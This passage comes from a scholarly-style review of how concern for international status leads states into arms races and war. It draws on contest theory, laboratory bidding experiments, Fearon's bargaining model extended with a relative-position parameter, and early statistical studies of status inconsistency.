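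Wohlforth later extended this idea in *Status Dilemmas and Interstate Conflict* (2014). In a *security dilemma*, states that want only to be safe alarm one another by arming. In a "status dilemma", states that want only to keep their rank alarm one another by asserting it. For example, two neighbours might each be content to share second place. One holds a naval review to remind others of its rank, the other takes the review as a bid for a higher one and holds a bigger review, and each keeps responding to the other. Neither had a status deficit at the start. If Wohlforth is right, the first premise is too strong, since a state may fight merely because it is unsure of its rank.

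An unclear ranking can also reduce tension, as long as nothing forces a comparison. At the Potsdam conference in 1945, Truman, Churchill and Stalin could not agree on who should enter the room first, so they walked in at the same moment through separate doors. Wohlforth's mechanism probably needs both an unclear ranking and an occasion, such as a border dispute, when only one state can come out ahead.

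### Refused recognition

Michelle Murray puts more of the responsibility on the established powers. *The Status of Status in World Politics*, MacDonald and Parent's review of four books on the subject, summarises her as arguing that when power shifts, spirals of competition and conflict arise mainly because rising powers' claims to status are not recognised. For example, a state might claim to be a world power and be refused. It then builds the battleships that world powers have, to make its claim harder to deny. The established powers see the battleships as a threat and refuse more firmly, and the state orders more battleships.

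This account is a problem for the third premise, because the deference that goes with status must be voluntary. A state can use its fleet to force a rival to give up a colony or attend a conference, but it is doubtful that a rival that attends under threat has recognised that state as an equal. Bystanders may still think more highly of the newcomer, and in time the rival's own diplomats may stop seeing it as an upstart. Even so, if a state mainly wants recognition from one particular government, attacking that government is a poor way to get it.

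Ward (2017), in *Status and the Challenge of Rising Powers*, traces how being refused status changes a rising state's domestic politics. The state first asks for a larger share of what the system offers, which Ward calls *distributive revisionism*. When the established powers refuse, people in the rising state gradually conclude that nothing it does will bring the rank it deserves, a condition he calls *status immobility*. The moderates' advice to be patient has failed, and hardliners either replace them or win them over. The state then seeks to overturn the system's rules and institutions, which is *radical revisionism*. Established powers find this much harder to grant than a larger share, so they refuse again, and the dispute may end in war.

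Ward argues that hardliners gain influence because many people share their anger, whereas Jack Snyder had presented them as politicians outbidding one another for nationalist votes. Ward's main evidence is that Germany before 1914, Japan between the wars and Germany after Versailles were refused the status they sought and ended up at war, while Britain accommodated the United States in the 1890s and the two did not fight.

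That is only one peaceful case, and Britain and the United States had other reasons to stay on good terms. Kanti Bajpai, reviewing the book in Wohlforth and colleagues, points out that Graham Allison lists sixteen power transitions and that Ward does not explain why he left most of them out. Bajpai also counted fewer than twenty primary sources in the bibliography, which is a serious weakness for a theory about what moderates and hardliners felt.

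### Whom the state would attack

These theories suggest different targets for a rising state that a council of leading powers has refused to admit. Renshon would expect it to look for a weaker opponent of similar or higher rank, perhaps a council member whose army has decayed, even if that opponent has done nothing to offend it. Wohlforth would expect conflict with a neighbour of almost equal strength, because nobody knows which of the two ranks higher. Murray's reasoning points to the members that voted against admission, however strong they are. Ward would expect the state's hardliners to turn on the council itself by walking out, breaking its treaties and confronting whoever defends them. Galtung's theory explains who attacks more than whom they attack, but the natural victim is whoever holds what the aggressor lacks, such as a thinly populated province.

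MacDonald and Parent find the causal pathways in this literature promising but often in tension, and one disagreement is over whether states fight out of anger or calculation. Many earlier researchers thought that states fought out of frustration after failing to rise. Renshon objects that this treats war as an outburst, when a government may have chosen it as the best way to change people's minds. Ward favors the emotional explanation and believes that people keep demanding change even when they understand how much they will suffer for it. Barnhart has also argued elsewhere that public humiliation pushes states to compete for status partly by making them angry. The choice of target should help distinguish the two motives, because a calculating government picks a fight it can win in front of the right audience, while an angry one attacks the state that insulted it even when it is likely to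 lose.

How to keep the peace depends partly on whether a state has too little status or an uncertain status. If two states are quarrelling because their ranks are unclear, an authoritative ruling on who comes first might end the quarrel, even for the loser. But if one of them already thinks it is ranked too low, the same ruling would confirm the insult. Galtung and Wohlforth do agree that a system where the same state leads on every scale should be fairly calm.

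Renshon's and Ward's theories also differ over who decides to use force. Renshon assumes that leaders share their state's grievance about its rank, while Ward argues that refusing the state a higher rank changes which leaders are in power. If Ward is right, a concession might prevent a war even when the present government has no interest in rank, by keeping that government in office.

### Can a state feel slighted?

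Galtung claimed that mismatched ranks produce crime among individuals, revolution among groups and war among nations. Many of the findings behind the other theories come from studies of individuals. But an insulted person decides for themselves whether to hit back, while in a state, the ambassador who gets a bad seat, the voters who read about it and the cabinet that declares war are different people. Renshon himself complains that talk of angry states confuses the individual level with the state level.

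*Social identity theory*, from psychology, offers a partial answer. It holds that people take some of their self-regard from the groups they belong to and want those groups to compare well with others. A minister can therefore feel a slight to the country almost as a slight to himself, so the explanation does not require the state itself to have feelings. Some ministers will feel such slights more than others. Powers suggests that status matters most when leaders are preoccupied with hierarchy, and thinks Renshon could have built this into his theory.

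That explains why individuals care about status, but not whose feelings shape policy. Ward (2019), in *Logics of stratified identity management in world politics*, criticises scholars who apply individual psychology to the state as if it were one large person. He asks instead how people with different interests and temperaments respond when they worry about their country's status. They may change what they identify with, or favour emulation, transformation or rejection. Clunan, another of the reviewers in Wohlforth and colleagues, disputes his criticism of how others have used social identity theory.

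On this view, a slight can lead to war through domestic politics, even if the leader doesn't care about rank. Count Thurn described a link of this kind when he warned about the Russian government's survival. This view makes a less definite prediction, because the same refusal of status may lead one country to arm and another to copy higher-ranked countries, depending on who wins the argument at home. In his earlier book, Ward at least predicts that hardliners will win after repeated refusals that look permanent.

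### Prestige in theories of power transition

Scholars of great-power war used a version of the first premise long before Renshon. In Robert Gilpin's theory, a dominant state sets the rules and the hierarchy of prestige while it is at its strongest. Power then grows at different rates in different countries, but prestige changes little. As Paul and colleagues explain, theorists in this tradition think the gap between power and prestige may close only through a war for leadership of the system. In A.F.K. Organski's power transition theory, war is likely when a challenger has drawn level with the dominant state and is also dissatisfied with the existing order.

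Researchers could count soldiers and steel, but they had great trouble measuring a state's dissatisfaction. Some inferred it from how little the state's alliances resembled those of the leading power. According to Jack Levy in the roundtable on Renshon, researchers came to play down dissatisfaction and concentrate on shifts in power. Levy and Andrew Greve brought dissatisfaction back into the explanation and treated unhappiness with status as an important part of it. In their study of the war of 1894–95, they argue that Japan fought China chiefly to win acceptance as a great power from the Europeans.

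But dissatisfaction in Organski's sense covers more than a status deficit. Schweller (2015), in *Rising Powers and Revisionism in Emerging International Orders*, writes that latecomers whose prestige lags behind their power typically seek more control over territory, other states, the world economy and the rules. A state could have the rank it thinks it deserves and still want different trade rules. The audience also differs. Barnhart observes that in power transition theory the dominant state's perceptions are the ones that matter, if anyone's do, while Renshon's theory requires a whole community to change its mind.

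Both theories may also overstate the threat from rising powers. H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-2* (2020) reports Steve Chan's objection that rising powers do not always want to revise the order and established powers do not always defend it. Lebow counts dominant powers seeking hegemony among the most aggressive states, though everyone already ranks them first. One could reply that these powers came to believe they were due more as they grew stronger. But if a state's due is whatever it wants, the first premise is true of every aggressor, which is the problem Galtung warned about.

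Rising power and a status deficit are hard to tell apart, because a state with a growing army also comes to think it deserves more status. A better test would be a state whose power has stayed the same for years while others have demoted it, for example by removing it from a council. The status argument gives a reason to expect conflict from such a state, while power transition theory gives no particular reason to expect it.

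## Contests for rank and the resources they waste

Governments can also compete for rank without fighting, by spending money. Suppose two countries each want the world's most admired navy. One orders two battleships, and the other orders two in reply. Their ranks stay the same, but both have gone without whatever else the money would have bought.

The economist Fred Hirsch described competition for rank in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). *What is a positional good?* (Tyssedal, 2025) argues that Hirsch used "positional goods" to mean goods whose supply is fixed or nearly fixed, such as Old Master paintings and leadership jobs. If more people want the same few top jobs, candidates have to study longer for jobs that once required less education. Hirsch called this a zero-sum game, but his main complaint was that it was worse than zero-sum, because the extra years of study are costly and create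 no extra jobs. He compared it to a crowd in which everyone stands on tiptoe and nobody sees any better, an image that gave the Harvard Crimson's 1977 review of the book its title, *Progress on Tiptoe*.

Robert Frank uses the term in a sense closer to its meaning in the study of status. In a lecture, *Does Rising Inequality Harm the Middle Class* (2004), he gives the example of job candidates who buy expensive suits to impress interviewers. Once they all do, each has the same chance of getting the job as before.

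Frank (2005), in *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses*, compares such spending to a military arms race. He notes that people care more about comparisons in some things than in others. Most would accept a smaller house if it were bigger than their neighbours' houses, but few would accept a shorter holiday on the same terms. He argues that countries likewise care more about how their weapons compare with a rival's than about how their living standards compare. If they cared equally about both, there would be no arms race, because each battleship would lower a country's rank in living standards as much as it raised its rank in naval power. Kashdan and Klein call this kind of assumption shaky when Frank uses it to justify taxes, since people may judge leisure and government activities by comparison too. The same doubt applies to states, some of which have competed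 over living standards as well as weapons.

### How much rivals spend

The economist Gordon Tullock proposed a simple model in 1980, which Sheremeta (2013), in *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*, sets out. In a *Tullock contest* each rival's chance of winning equals its share of total spending, and nobody gets any money back. Say that first place is worth V to each of n navies. If one navy spends x and the others together spend S, its expected gain is

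V × x/(x + S) − x.

Spending one more unit costs 1 and raises the first term by about VS/(x + S)². The navy therefore does best to stop where VS/(x + S)² = 1. If the navies are alike they all spend the same, so S = (n − 1)x and x + S = nx. Putting these into the condition gives

x = (n − 1)V/n²,

and total spending is n times as much, or (n − 1)V/n. This is an equilibrium, meaning that no navy could do better by changing its own budget while the others kept theirs.

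With V = 100, two navies spend 25 each. Each has an even chance of a prize worth 100, so it expects to gain 50 − 25 = 25. If one cut its budget to 15, it would expect to gain only 22.5, and if it raised its budget to 35, about 23.3. Five navies spend 16 each, or 80 in total, and each expects to gain 4. The share of the prize's value that rivals spend competing for it, called *rent dissipation*, is a half with two navies and four-fifths with five. If the two navies agreed to draw lots instead, each would still have an even chance and would save 25.

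Unequal rivals spend less than equal ones. If one of two navies has to pay four times as much for the same ship, each spends 16 in equilibrium, and the navy paying more per ship gets a fleet a quarter the size of its rival's. Total spending falls from 50 to 32. This fits Wohlforth's view that competition for status is fiercest between states that are nearly equal, although he was writing about war and the model covers only budgets.

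The amount wasted also depends on how reliably the bigger spender wins. In a Tullock contest, a navy that accounts for 60 per cent of the spending loses four times in ten. Sheremeta (2018), in *Experimental Research on Contests*, shows how to vary this reliability by raising each rival's spending to a power r before calculating their shares of the total. When r is 1, this is the contest above. When r is 2, two navies spend 50 each, and their combined spending equals the full value of the prize.

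If r is infinite, the highest spender always wins, and the contest becomes an *all-pay auction*. Suppose that both navies value first place at 100 and both know this. Neither can settle on a fixed budget. If one always spent 40, the other would spend 41, and the first would then want to spend 42. Near 100, giving up would become the better choice, and the remaining navy could then win by spending a single unit.

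In the only equilibrium, each navy chooses its budget at random, with every amount from 0 to 100 equally likely. A navy that spends x then wins with probability x/100, so its expected gain is 100 × x/100 − x = 0, whatever x is. Each navy spends 50 on average, so together they spend an average of 100, the full value of the prize, though the total in a particular race could be close to 0 or close to 200.

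### Prize gaps, luck and sabotage

Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, explicitly included luck in the contest. They wanted to explain why a vice-president's salary may triple on the day of promotion to company president. They argued that the president's salary is a prize that makes everyone lower down work harder.

In their model two workers each produce an output equal to their effort plus a random amount. The one with the higher output receives W₁ and the other receives W₂. Each worker does best to increase effort μ until

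C′(μ) = (W₁ − W₂) × g(0),

where C′(μ) is the cost of a little more effort. The term g(0) measures how likely it is that the two workers' luck almost cancels out, so that a little more effort would decide the winner. Effort therefore rises with the gap between the prizes, and raising both prizes equally has no effect on it. Effort falls as luck becomes more important, because close finishes become rarer. If luck follows a normal distribution, doubling its standard deviation halves g(0).

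The size of the gap matters for states as well. In the earlier example of four states sharing 100 points of status, changing places with the leader was worth 2 points to the second-ranked state in one system and 58 in the other. If luck mattered equally in both, the second-ranked state would have 29 times as much reason to make a little more effort in the system with the larger gap.

Lazear argued in *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics* (1989) that a large pay gap between winner and loser also rewards *sabotage*, effort spent on lowering a rival's performance. Only the difference between the two workers' outputs decides the winner, so reducing a rival's output by one unit helps a worker exactly as much as producing one more unit. Lazear concluded that a firm whose employees can easily harm one another may do better to pay them more equally, even if they then work less hard.

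One of the two navies might likewise bribe a foreign shipyard to use poor steel in the other's ships, if that cost less than another battleship. Sabotage is less attractive when there are many rivals, because the saboteur pays the whole cost and the other rivals also benefit when one navy is damaged. Building a better ship improves a navy's position against all of them. In laboratory tournaments, some people sabotage their rivals when the rules allow it.

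### When the prize is a place in the ranking

A navy that rises to first place pushes another down, whereas a worker who wins a bonus takes no money from the loser. In *Contests for Status*, Moldovanu, Sela and Shi (2007) model this by treating status as the prize and defining it as the number of rivals in lower classes minus the number in higher classes. If observers rank five navies separately, their status is 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. If observers only distinguish the leader from the rest, the leader has 4 and each of the others has −1. The total is zero in both cases, as it is for any way of dividing the navies into classes.

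The formula treats each step in a full ranking as equal in size. This is convenient, but it leaves out the uneven gaps between ranks that O'Neill thought important.

Moldovanu and his co-authors ask how an employer should divide people into classes to get the most work out of them. They find that the top class should always contain just one person. Below that, a separate rank for everyone works best if ability is fairly plentiful, while a single lower class works best if outstanding talent is rare. Nobody designs the ranking of states to make them spend as much as possible, so the result applies to them only loosely. But it suggests that how hard states compete depends partly on which differences observers notice. For example, a navy with no hope of coming first has a reason to compete for third place only if somebody distinguishes third from fourth.

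Defining status in this way also changes how much a race wastes. Suppose that first place is worth +50 to each of two navies and second place is worth −50. The gap is still 100, so in a Tullock contest each still spends 25. The possible gain and loss now cancel out, so each navy expects to end up at −25. All 50 units spent are a loss to the pair, because the ranking had no combined value for them to share. By the usual measure, the race has used up only half the prize.

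Dropping out would be even worse for either navy, since one that spends nothing is sure to come second and ends up at −50. A firm that dislikes its odds of winning a government contract can stay out and lose nothing, but a state cannot so easily withdraw from a contest for rank, because others will rank it anyway.

### Overspending in the laboratory

People in experiments usually spend even more than these models predict. In a typical experiment, students receive some money and decide how much of it to spend on a chance of winning a prize. Sheremeta's 2013 review covers 30 studies of the Tullock contest, and 28 of them found significant overspending. Median spending was 72 per cent above the prediction, which in the naval example would mean each navy spent 43 instead of 25. The excess in those 28 studies ranged from 10 to 256 per cent, and in several experiments the average participant lost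 money.

More recent experiments have found much the same. Nelson and Ryvkin (2024), in *Contests with sequential moves*, had 333 students compete in groups of three for a prize of 240 points. When all three chose simultaneously, theory predicted total spending of 160 points. The groups spent an average of 254.5, more than the prize was worth. In the two-stage contests of *Feedback in Dynamic Contests* (2025), total bids exceeded the value of the prize about 10 per cent of the time, which should never happen in equilibrium.

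The models are better at predicting what makes spending rise or fall. In a 2018 review, Sheremeta reports that total effort grows with the size of the prize and the number of contestants, and shrinks when luck matters more or when the contestants are unequal. In rank-order tournaments, average effort is also close to the prediction. Contests between groups produce even more overspending than contests between individuals. This is relevant to states, although the groups studied were made up of students and were much smaller than a ministry.

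One explanation for the overspending is that people make mistakes. Sheremeta ran a four-player contest in which the predicted spending was 22.5 each, and gave some participants a budget of 60 and others 40. People choosing at random would average 30 with the larger budget and 20 with the smaller one. The actual averages were 29.3 and 21.0, so the overspending disappeared with the smaller budget. These results are good evidence for confusion, though Sheremeta notes that people with a larger budget may also spend more because they feel richer.

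Mistakes of this kind are hard to unlearn because they lose little on average. In the naval example, a navy that spends 50 against a rival's 25 still expects to gain about 17, compared with 25 if it had chosen correctly. Because it either wins or loses each race, it would need many races to notice the difference.

Experience seems to reduce overspending. Chowdhury and Marini (2023), in a comment also called *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*, reanalysed the same 30 studies and found more overspending in contests that people played only once, whereas Sheremeta had found no significant difference. The new result needs confirming because it depends on adding a measure of each country's ethnic, linguistic and religious diversity, and rests on only 39 averages from five Western countries.

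The other leading explanation is that people enjoy winning. After 30 rounds with a prize of 120, Sheremeta asked participants to bid for a prize of zero and told them they would have to pay their bids. More than 40 per cent still bid something, and those who did tended to have spent more when the prize was 120. Some may have bid only because an experimenter had asked them to, but they are unlikely to have all been confused after 30 rounds and a plain warning.

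Nelson and Ryvkin tested this explanation more strictly. They calculated that their students would have to value the enjoyment of winning at about half the prize to account for the overspending in the last rounds of the simultaneous contest. When students moved in turn, total spending was between 182 and 210 points, but it should have been between 270 and 284 if they enjoyed winning just as much as in the simultaneous contest.

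The model's predictions were wrong mainly about the students who moved first. They were expected to spend heavily and the later movers to give way. Instead, the later movers fought back, and the first movers learned to spend less. A government that hopes to discourage its rivals with a large early building programme may also be wrong to expect them to give way.

Other explanations account for parts of the evidence. People tend to underestimate large probabilities and overestimate small ones, which could explain some overspending in big groups. But with only two contestants, this bias should make people spend too little, and they generally do not. Some participants also seem to want to earn more than their rivals. Shakun Mago and colleagues, whose work Sheremeta reviews, estimated that 67 per cent of their participants behaved this way. This preference also matters for bargaining before a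 war.

Live auctions can also lead people to overspend. In *Opposite effects of human and optimising-machine labels on escalation*, Ferraz and Houf (2026) had 1,395 people bid in pairs for a prize of 100 points, with both bidders paying what they bid. Someone who has bid 95 against a rival's 100 loses 95 by stopping, but only 5 by bidding 105 and winning. The rival then faces the same choice. Over 30 rounds, 14.2 per cent of pairs had an average closing price above the value of the prize, a price at which even the winner loses.

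This trap can catch people who get no pleasure from winning, but it does not explain all of the participants' bidding. More than half of what the typical participant added to the price came from raising their own bid when they were already ahead, perhaps to look determined. Participants also bid higher if they knew the opponent was or might be human, and lower if they knew it might be a machine trained to play optimally, regardless of which opponent they actually had.

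Mistakes probably explain much of what beginners overspend, and the enjoyment of winning explains some of the rest. Neither is a desire for status in the full sense. Most participants are anonymous, so a winner gains no agreed place in a group and nobody defers to them afterwards. If people mainly hoped to impress others, they should spend more when the others can see who they are. But Mago and colleagues found that participants spent less when the experimenters displayed their photographs, perhaps because they felt closer to one another.

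### From budgets to wars

None of these models includes violence. A naval race could use up the whole value of first place without any fighting, while a border dispute on which the rivals spend little could kill thousands. The models explain why rivals spend so much on a prize they could have awarded by lot, but not why they would go to war over it. An expensive race might even replace a war if it settles who ranks first.

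Some of the spending also buys something useful. Lazear and Rosen found that a tournament with well-chosen prizes can produce an efficient amount of work, because the employer benefits from the losers' work as well as the winner's. Battleships can protect merchant ships, and a space programme can launch weather satellites. If a navy spends 25 and would have spent 10 anyway to protect trade, the competition for rank accounts for only 15.

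Rivals for status also cannot always use the remedies that work in contests for money. Sheremeta's 2013 review describes experiments in which two contestants who could talk to each other usually agreed to spend almost nothing, and others in which people tossed a coin for the prize. Two governments could agree to limit their fleets, but they could not settle their rank by tossing a coin, because winning the toss would not make other countries admire the winner's navy.

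The hardest problem is that the value of the prize, V, is an assumption. It was set at 100 in the naval example, and every spending figure there is proportional to it. Moldovanu and his co-authors acknowledge a warning from the economist Andrew Postlewaite that someone who may freely adjust people's preferences can explain anything. Inferring the value of rank from spending is no more reliable. An analyst who saw two navies spend 43 each would calculate from Tullock's formula that first place was worth 172 to them, but students each spend 43 percent of the prize's value, which would make first place worth only 100.

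What a government buys may be better evidence that it wants rank than how much it spends. A government that wants rank should prefer ships that foreigners can see and admire, even when submarines would defend the country better for the same money. It should also lose interest in a type of ship once other countries stop admiring it, even if the ship is still as useful in battle.

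## When caring about rank leaves no acceptable bargain

Two governments that have spent heavily on battleships can still settle a dispute without using them. Fearon explains why they normally should, using an example in which two players divide $100. Either can instead start a fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is therefore worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each, so both do better with any split that gives each of them more than $30. The bargaining range for either player's share runs from $30 to $70, and its width of $40 equals their combined costs of fighting.

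The same holds for other odds. Suppose the prize is worth 1, side 1 would win a war with probability p, and fighting would cost the two sides c₁ and c₂. Side 1 will accept any share above p − c₁, and side 2 will concede any share below p + c₂, so the range is c₁ + c₂ wide. Fearon measures these costs relative to the value of the prize, so if rank makes a disputed island twice as valuable to both governments, costs of 0.1 each fall to 0.05 and the range narrows from 0.2 to 0.1. A higher stake can never close the range, because the costs stay above zero.

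Fearon gives three reasons why the sides may still fight. One is that they may have private information about their strength or resolve, and reasons to misrepresent it. On 21 July 1914 Sazonov warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia, but Germany's leaders knew he had reason to say so whether or not he meant it. Three days earlier their foreign secretary had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

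The sides may also be unable to commit to a deal. A state growing stronger can promise not to exploit its strength later, but nobody can hold it to the promise, so its rival may prefer to fight now. Finally, the prize may be indivisible. Fearon finds this reason the least convincing, but it seems to fit disputes over rank best, since only one state can be first.

### Adding concern for relative position

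In Fearon's model, each side cares only about its own result. A variation that is not his changes only that assumption, so that each side values its own result minus θ (theta) times its rival's. A side with a θ of 0 ignores its rival's result, and a side with a θ of 1 cares only about the difference between the two results.

If side 1 receives a share x, it values the deal at

x − θ(1 − x) = (1 + θ)x − θ.

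If they fight, side 1 expects p − c₁ and side 2 expects 1 − p − c₂, so side 1 values war at

(p − c₁) − θ(1 − p − c₂) = (1 + θ)p − θ − c₁ + θc₂.

Side 1 therefore prefers the deal if x is greater than

p − (c₁ − θc₂)/(1 + θ).

The same steps for side 2 show that it prefers the deal if x is less than

p + (c₂ − θc₁)/(1 + θ).

Subtracting the lower limit from the upper one gives the width of the bargaining range:

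(c₁ + c₂)(1 − θ)/(1 + θ).

Concern for rank narrows the range but closes it only when relative position is all that matters. With costs of 0.1 each, the width is 0.2 when θ is 0, about 0.067 when θ is 0.5, and zero when θ is 1. At even odds, side 1 could receive between 0.4 and 0.6 of the prize if θ is 0, and between 0.467 and 0.533 if θ is 0.5. If θ is 1, only an equal split is left, and neither side prefers it to war, because equal losses leave the difference between them unchanged.

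Theta matters because it turns the rival's losses in a war into a benefit. It does not change which splits a side likes best. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) argues that dividing a fixed good is always relative. When China and India agreed in 1993 to respect a border that China had largely imposed, any land China kept was land India did not get. A government wants a larger share whether it cares about its own total or about the gap between its total and its rival's.

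That assumption may be too strong. If governments compare only their shares of the prize and get no satisfaction from the rival's casualties, the width becomes (c₁ + c₂)/(1 + θ), which is still 0.1 when θ is 1. Sinking a rival's fleet would probably lower its rank, but killing its conscripts might not, so most wars presumably fall between the two formulas.

Unequal costs shift the range as well. Suppose war would cost side 1 0.05 and side 2 0.15, with even odds and a θ of 0.5. Side 1 then insists on at least 0.517, which is more than the half it would win on average by fighting. It is more willing to go without a deal because a war would hurt its rival more.

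### Less room for error

Suppose each side thinks it has a 55 per cent chance of winning. They cannot both be right, and each wants 0.05 more of the prize than it would at even odds. If θ is 0, each wants at least 0.45 of the prize, and they can still agree. If θ is 0.5, each wants at least 0.517, which adds up to more than the whole prize. A settlement is possible only if the two sides' combined overconfidence is less than the width of the bargaining range.

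Real misjudgements can be much larger than that. According to Fearon, Russia's leaders were almost certain before the war of 1904–05 that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his own side a fifty-fifty chance. Their estimates added up to nearly 150 per cent, enough to eliminate a bargaining range of 0.2 even if neither government had cared about rank.

A government may also misjudge how much a war would cost its rival. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, describes the resulting trade-off: a more generous offer makes war less likely, but leaves less for the government that makes it. Say that side 1 makes one take-it-or-leave-it offer. It knows that the odds are even and that its own costs are 0.1, but only that side 2's costs lie between 0 and 0.2, with every value equally likely. Its best offer leads side 2 to fight whenever side 2's costs are below

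(0.2 − 0.1(1 − θ))/(2 − θ).

If θ is 0, side 1 demands 0.55 of the prize, and side 2 fights if its costs are below 0.05, which happens a quarter of the time. If θ is 0.5, side 1 demands only 0.533, but side 2 fights half the time. War is twice as likely despite the smaller demand because side 2 is harder to satisfy and side 1 has less to lose from a refusal. A moderate concern for rank can therefore help cause a war even when some settlement would have suited both sides.

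### Dividing first place

Those sides could divide the prize in any proportion, but first place cannot be divided. Suppose first place is worth 1 and second place nothing, neither side cares about the other's losses, and war again reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. If each side is equally likely to win, war is worth 0.4 to each. Conceding first place without compensation is worth 0, so neither side will do so.

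One government could pay the other to step aside. Fearon notes that President McKinley explored buying Cuba from Spain in 1898 to avoid a war over it. Here a payment of 0.5 would leave each government with 0.5, which is better than fighting. But a government that openly takes the money shows that it would give up rank for a price, and one that pays may look as if it had to buy deference it could not earn. If the recipient loses s in status from the publicity, it needs a payment of at least 0.4 + s. The payer will offer at most 0.6, so the deal fails if s exceeds 0.2. A secret payment avoids this loss unless it leaks. The size of s is a guess, and it may be small where the money can pass as aid or trade.

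Offering respect may work better than offering money. Eswaran and Neary (2018) model conflicts over sacred goods, in which costly symbolic gestures acknowledging the other side's values can open negotiations. When the groups make such gestures, their combined welfare rises, though negotiation is less likely if one side is far stronger. A gesture of deference should work even better in a conflict over rank, because deference is part of what the rival wants.

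Two states could also call themselves joint first. If that is worth 0.5 to each, both prefer it to war. But a shared title may be worth less than half as much as a sole one, and if it is worth less than 0.4 to each state, both prefer war. Sharing also fails when one state is much more likely to win. A state with an 80 per cent chance of winning values war at 0.7, so it will not accept a tie. In principle the two could take turns, with the stronger state first for between 70 and 90 per cent of the time. Fearon imagines the rival candidates for the Spanish throne before the Franco-Prussian War alternating in this way, but admits that it would have broken too many conventions to work. Rank is harder to rotate than the chair of a council because it depends on other governments' opinions, which are unlikely to change on a schedule.

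Fearon reports that Mafia bosses have used lotteries to share out construction contracts. Powell argues that because states could use a lottery too, indivisibility is not a separate explanation for war. If two states draw lots at the odds they would face in a war, each has the same chance of winning the prize and saves the cost of fighting, so each expects a payoff of 0.5 instead of 0.4. He thinks states don't do this because the loser may refuse to accept the result. He compares the problem to arbitration, which is of little use if the losing party can still go to court.

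Powell's argument holds only if the lottery and the war award the same prize. That is a reasonable assumption for territory but a doubtful one for rank, because a lottery can assign a seat or a title but not the esteem that usually goes with it. Indivisibility is therefore a more serious obstacle for status than Powell allows. It still does not explain why the states have to fight, because both would prefer a less destructive test of strength if observers found it equally convincing.

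The two states could also be ranked on several scales, so that one leads in naval power and the other in science. If each state's speciality accounts for 0.7 of the value it places on being first, each gets 0.7 without a war. This works only if they care about different things, and it may not last because, as Galtung and Wohlforth both argued, leading on one scale encourages a state to claim more.

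Governments may hold out for a better division of a prize even when they can divide it. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argues that the longer states expect an agreement to last, the harder they bargain over its terms. Russia and Japan, for example, have put up with decades of poor relations and lost trade over the Kuril Islands. A treaty that settled two states' ranks for a generation would be hard to conclude for the same reason, though the usual result would be a costly stalemate rather than war.

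### The debate over relative gains

Political scientists argued about a similar problem in the 1980s and 1990s. Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, maintained that states turn down profitable cooperation if they expect their partners to gain more. Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, examines the formula that Grieco used. A state that gains V while its partner gains W has a utility of

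V − k(W − V),

where k is its sensitivity to the gap. In Lieshout's example a state would gain 25 and its partner 60. If k is 0.7, its utility is 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, so it still cooperates. Lieshout also objects that Grieco overlooked what happens without a deal. A state that faces destruction will accept an ally even if the ally gains far more from the alliance.

Grieco's formula is equivalent to the one with θ, because dividing it by 1 + k gives V − [k/(1 + k)]W. So θ is k/(1 + k), and the width of the bargaining range is (c₁ + c₂)/(1 + 2k). However large k is, θ stays below 1 and the range stays open. Grieco was writing about cooperation in general, but two states of the kind he described would always have some split of a divisible prize that both preferred to war.

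Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, traced the concern for relative gains to the constraints states face rather than to their preferences. Fearon (1998) argued that those constraints block a mutually beneficial deal only when states can neither promise not to use today's advantage to extract more tomorrow nor divide the gains in a way that preserves their present bargaining power. Duncan Snidal pointed out that nobody had explained why states could not divide the gains this way. The partner who gains 60 could transfer 17.5 to the partner who gains 25, leaving each with 42.5. Grieco replied that states do sometimes receive unequal gains, and that it was implausible to expect them to routinely bargain such worries away.

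If Powell is right about the constraints, a government should stop objecting to a deal once it has a reliable guarantee that its partner will never turn its gains into threats. A government that wants rank for its own sake would still object. But a government that wants rank for the deference it brings in later disputes also has reason to worry about bargaining power, since giving up rank now may mean giving up more later. In Powell's 2006 model, if war destroys a fifth of the prize and governments are very patient, a declining state prefers to attack when its rival's chance of winning is about to rise by more than 25 percentage points. Few losses of rank could raise a rival's chance of winning that much on their own.

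Snidal also argued that relative gains matter less as the number of states grows. The model with θ shows why. If a state compares itself with the average of four others and fights one of them, its rival's losses improve its position, but both fall behind the three bystanders. The rival counts for only a quarter as much in the comparison, so even if θ is 1, costs of 0.1 each leave a range 0.12 wide. The range disappears only when two governments care about nothing except their position relative to each other.

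## Statistical evidence on status deficits and war

Since the early 1970s, political scientists have used records of wars and embassies to study how much governments care about rank. Most have compared each state's power with its status. If a status deficit makes war more likely, states whose status is low relative to their power should start more conflicts than other states.

### Early studies of status inconsistency

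The first researchers to study status deficits and war statistically were testing Galtung's idea that mismatched ranks lead to aggression. They measured the status others gave a state by the number of diplomats it received, and the status it would feel it deserved by its military and industrial capacity. Renshon lists their mixed results in the *Introduction* to *Fighting for Status*. Michael Wallace found that status inconsistency was associated with more war, Maurice East that it was associated with less, and James Lee Ray that it made no difference. Manus Midlarsky and, much later, Zeev Maoz agreed with Wallace. Charles Gochman found a link only for some major powers in some periods, and Thomas Volgy and Stacey Mayhall found one that changed direction in the 1960s.

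| Study | States and years | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace, 1971 and 1973 | 26 "central" states, 1820–1964 | Total inconsistency and total conflict | More war 15 years later |
| East, 1972 | All states, 1946–65 | Total inconsistency and total conflict | Less conflict |
| Ray, 1974 | 10 European powers, 1816–1970 | Each state's inconsistency and its wars | No relationship |
| Midlarsky, 1975 | All states, 1870–1945 | Each state's average inconsistency and its wars | More war |
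| Gochman, 1980 | 9 major powers, 1820–1970 | Each state's inconsistency and its wars | More war for some states in some periods |
| Volgy and Mayhall, 1995 | All states, 1950–87 | Total inconsistency and total conflict | More conflict in 1950–64, less in 1964–80 |
| Maoz, 2010 | All states, 1816–2000 | Single states, pairs of states and the whole system | More war in all three |

Renshon thinks the results conflict because the researchers tested different hypotheses on different sets of states. He adds that nobody had studied every state over the whole period for which data exist, though one study on his own list, by Maoz, comes very close.

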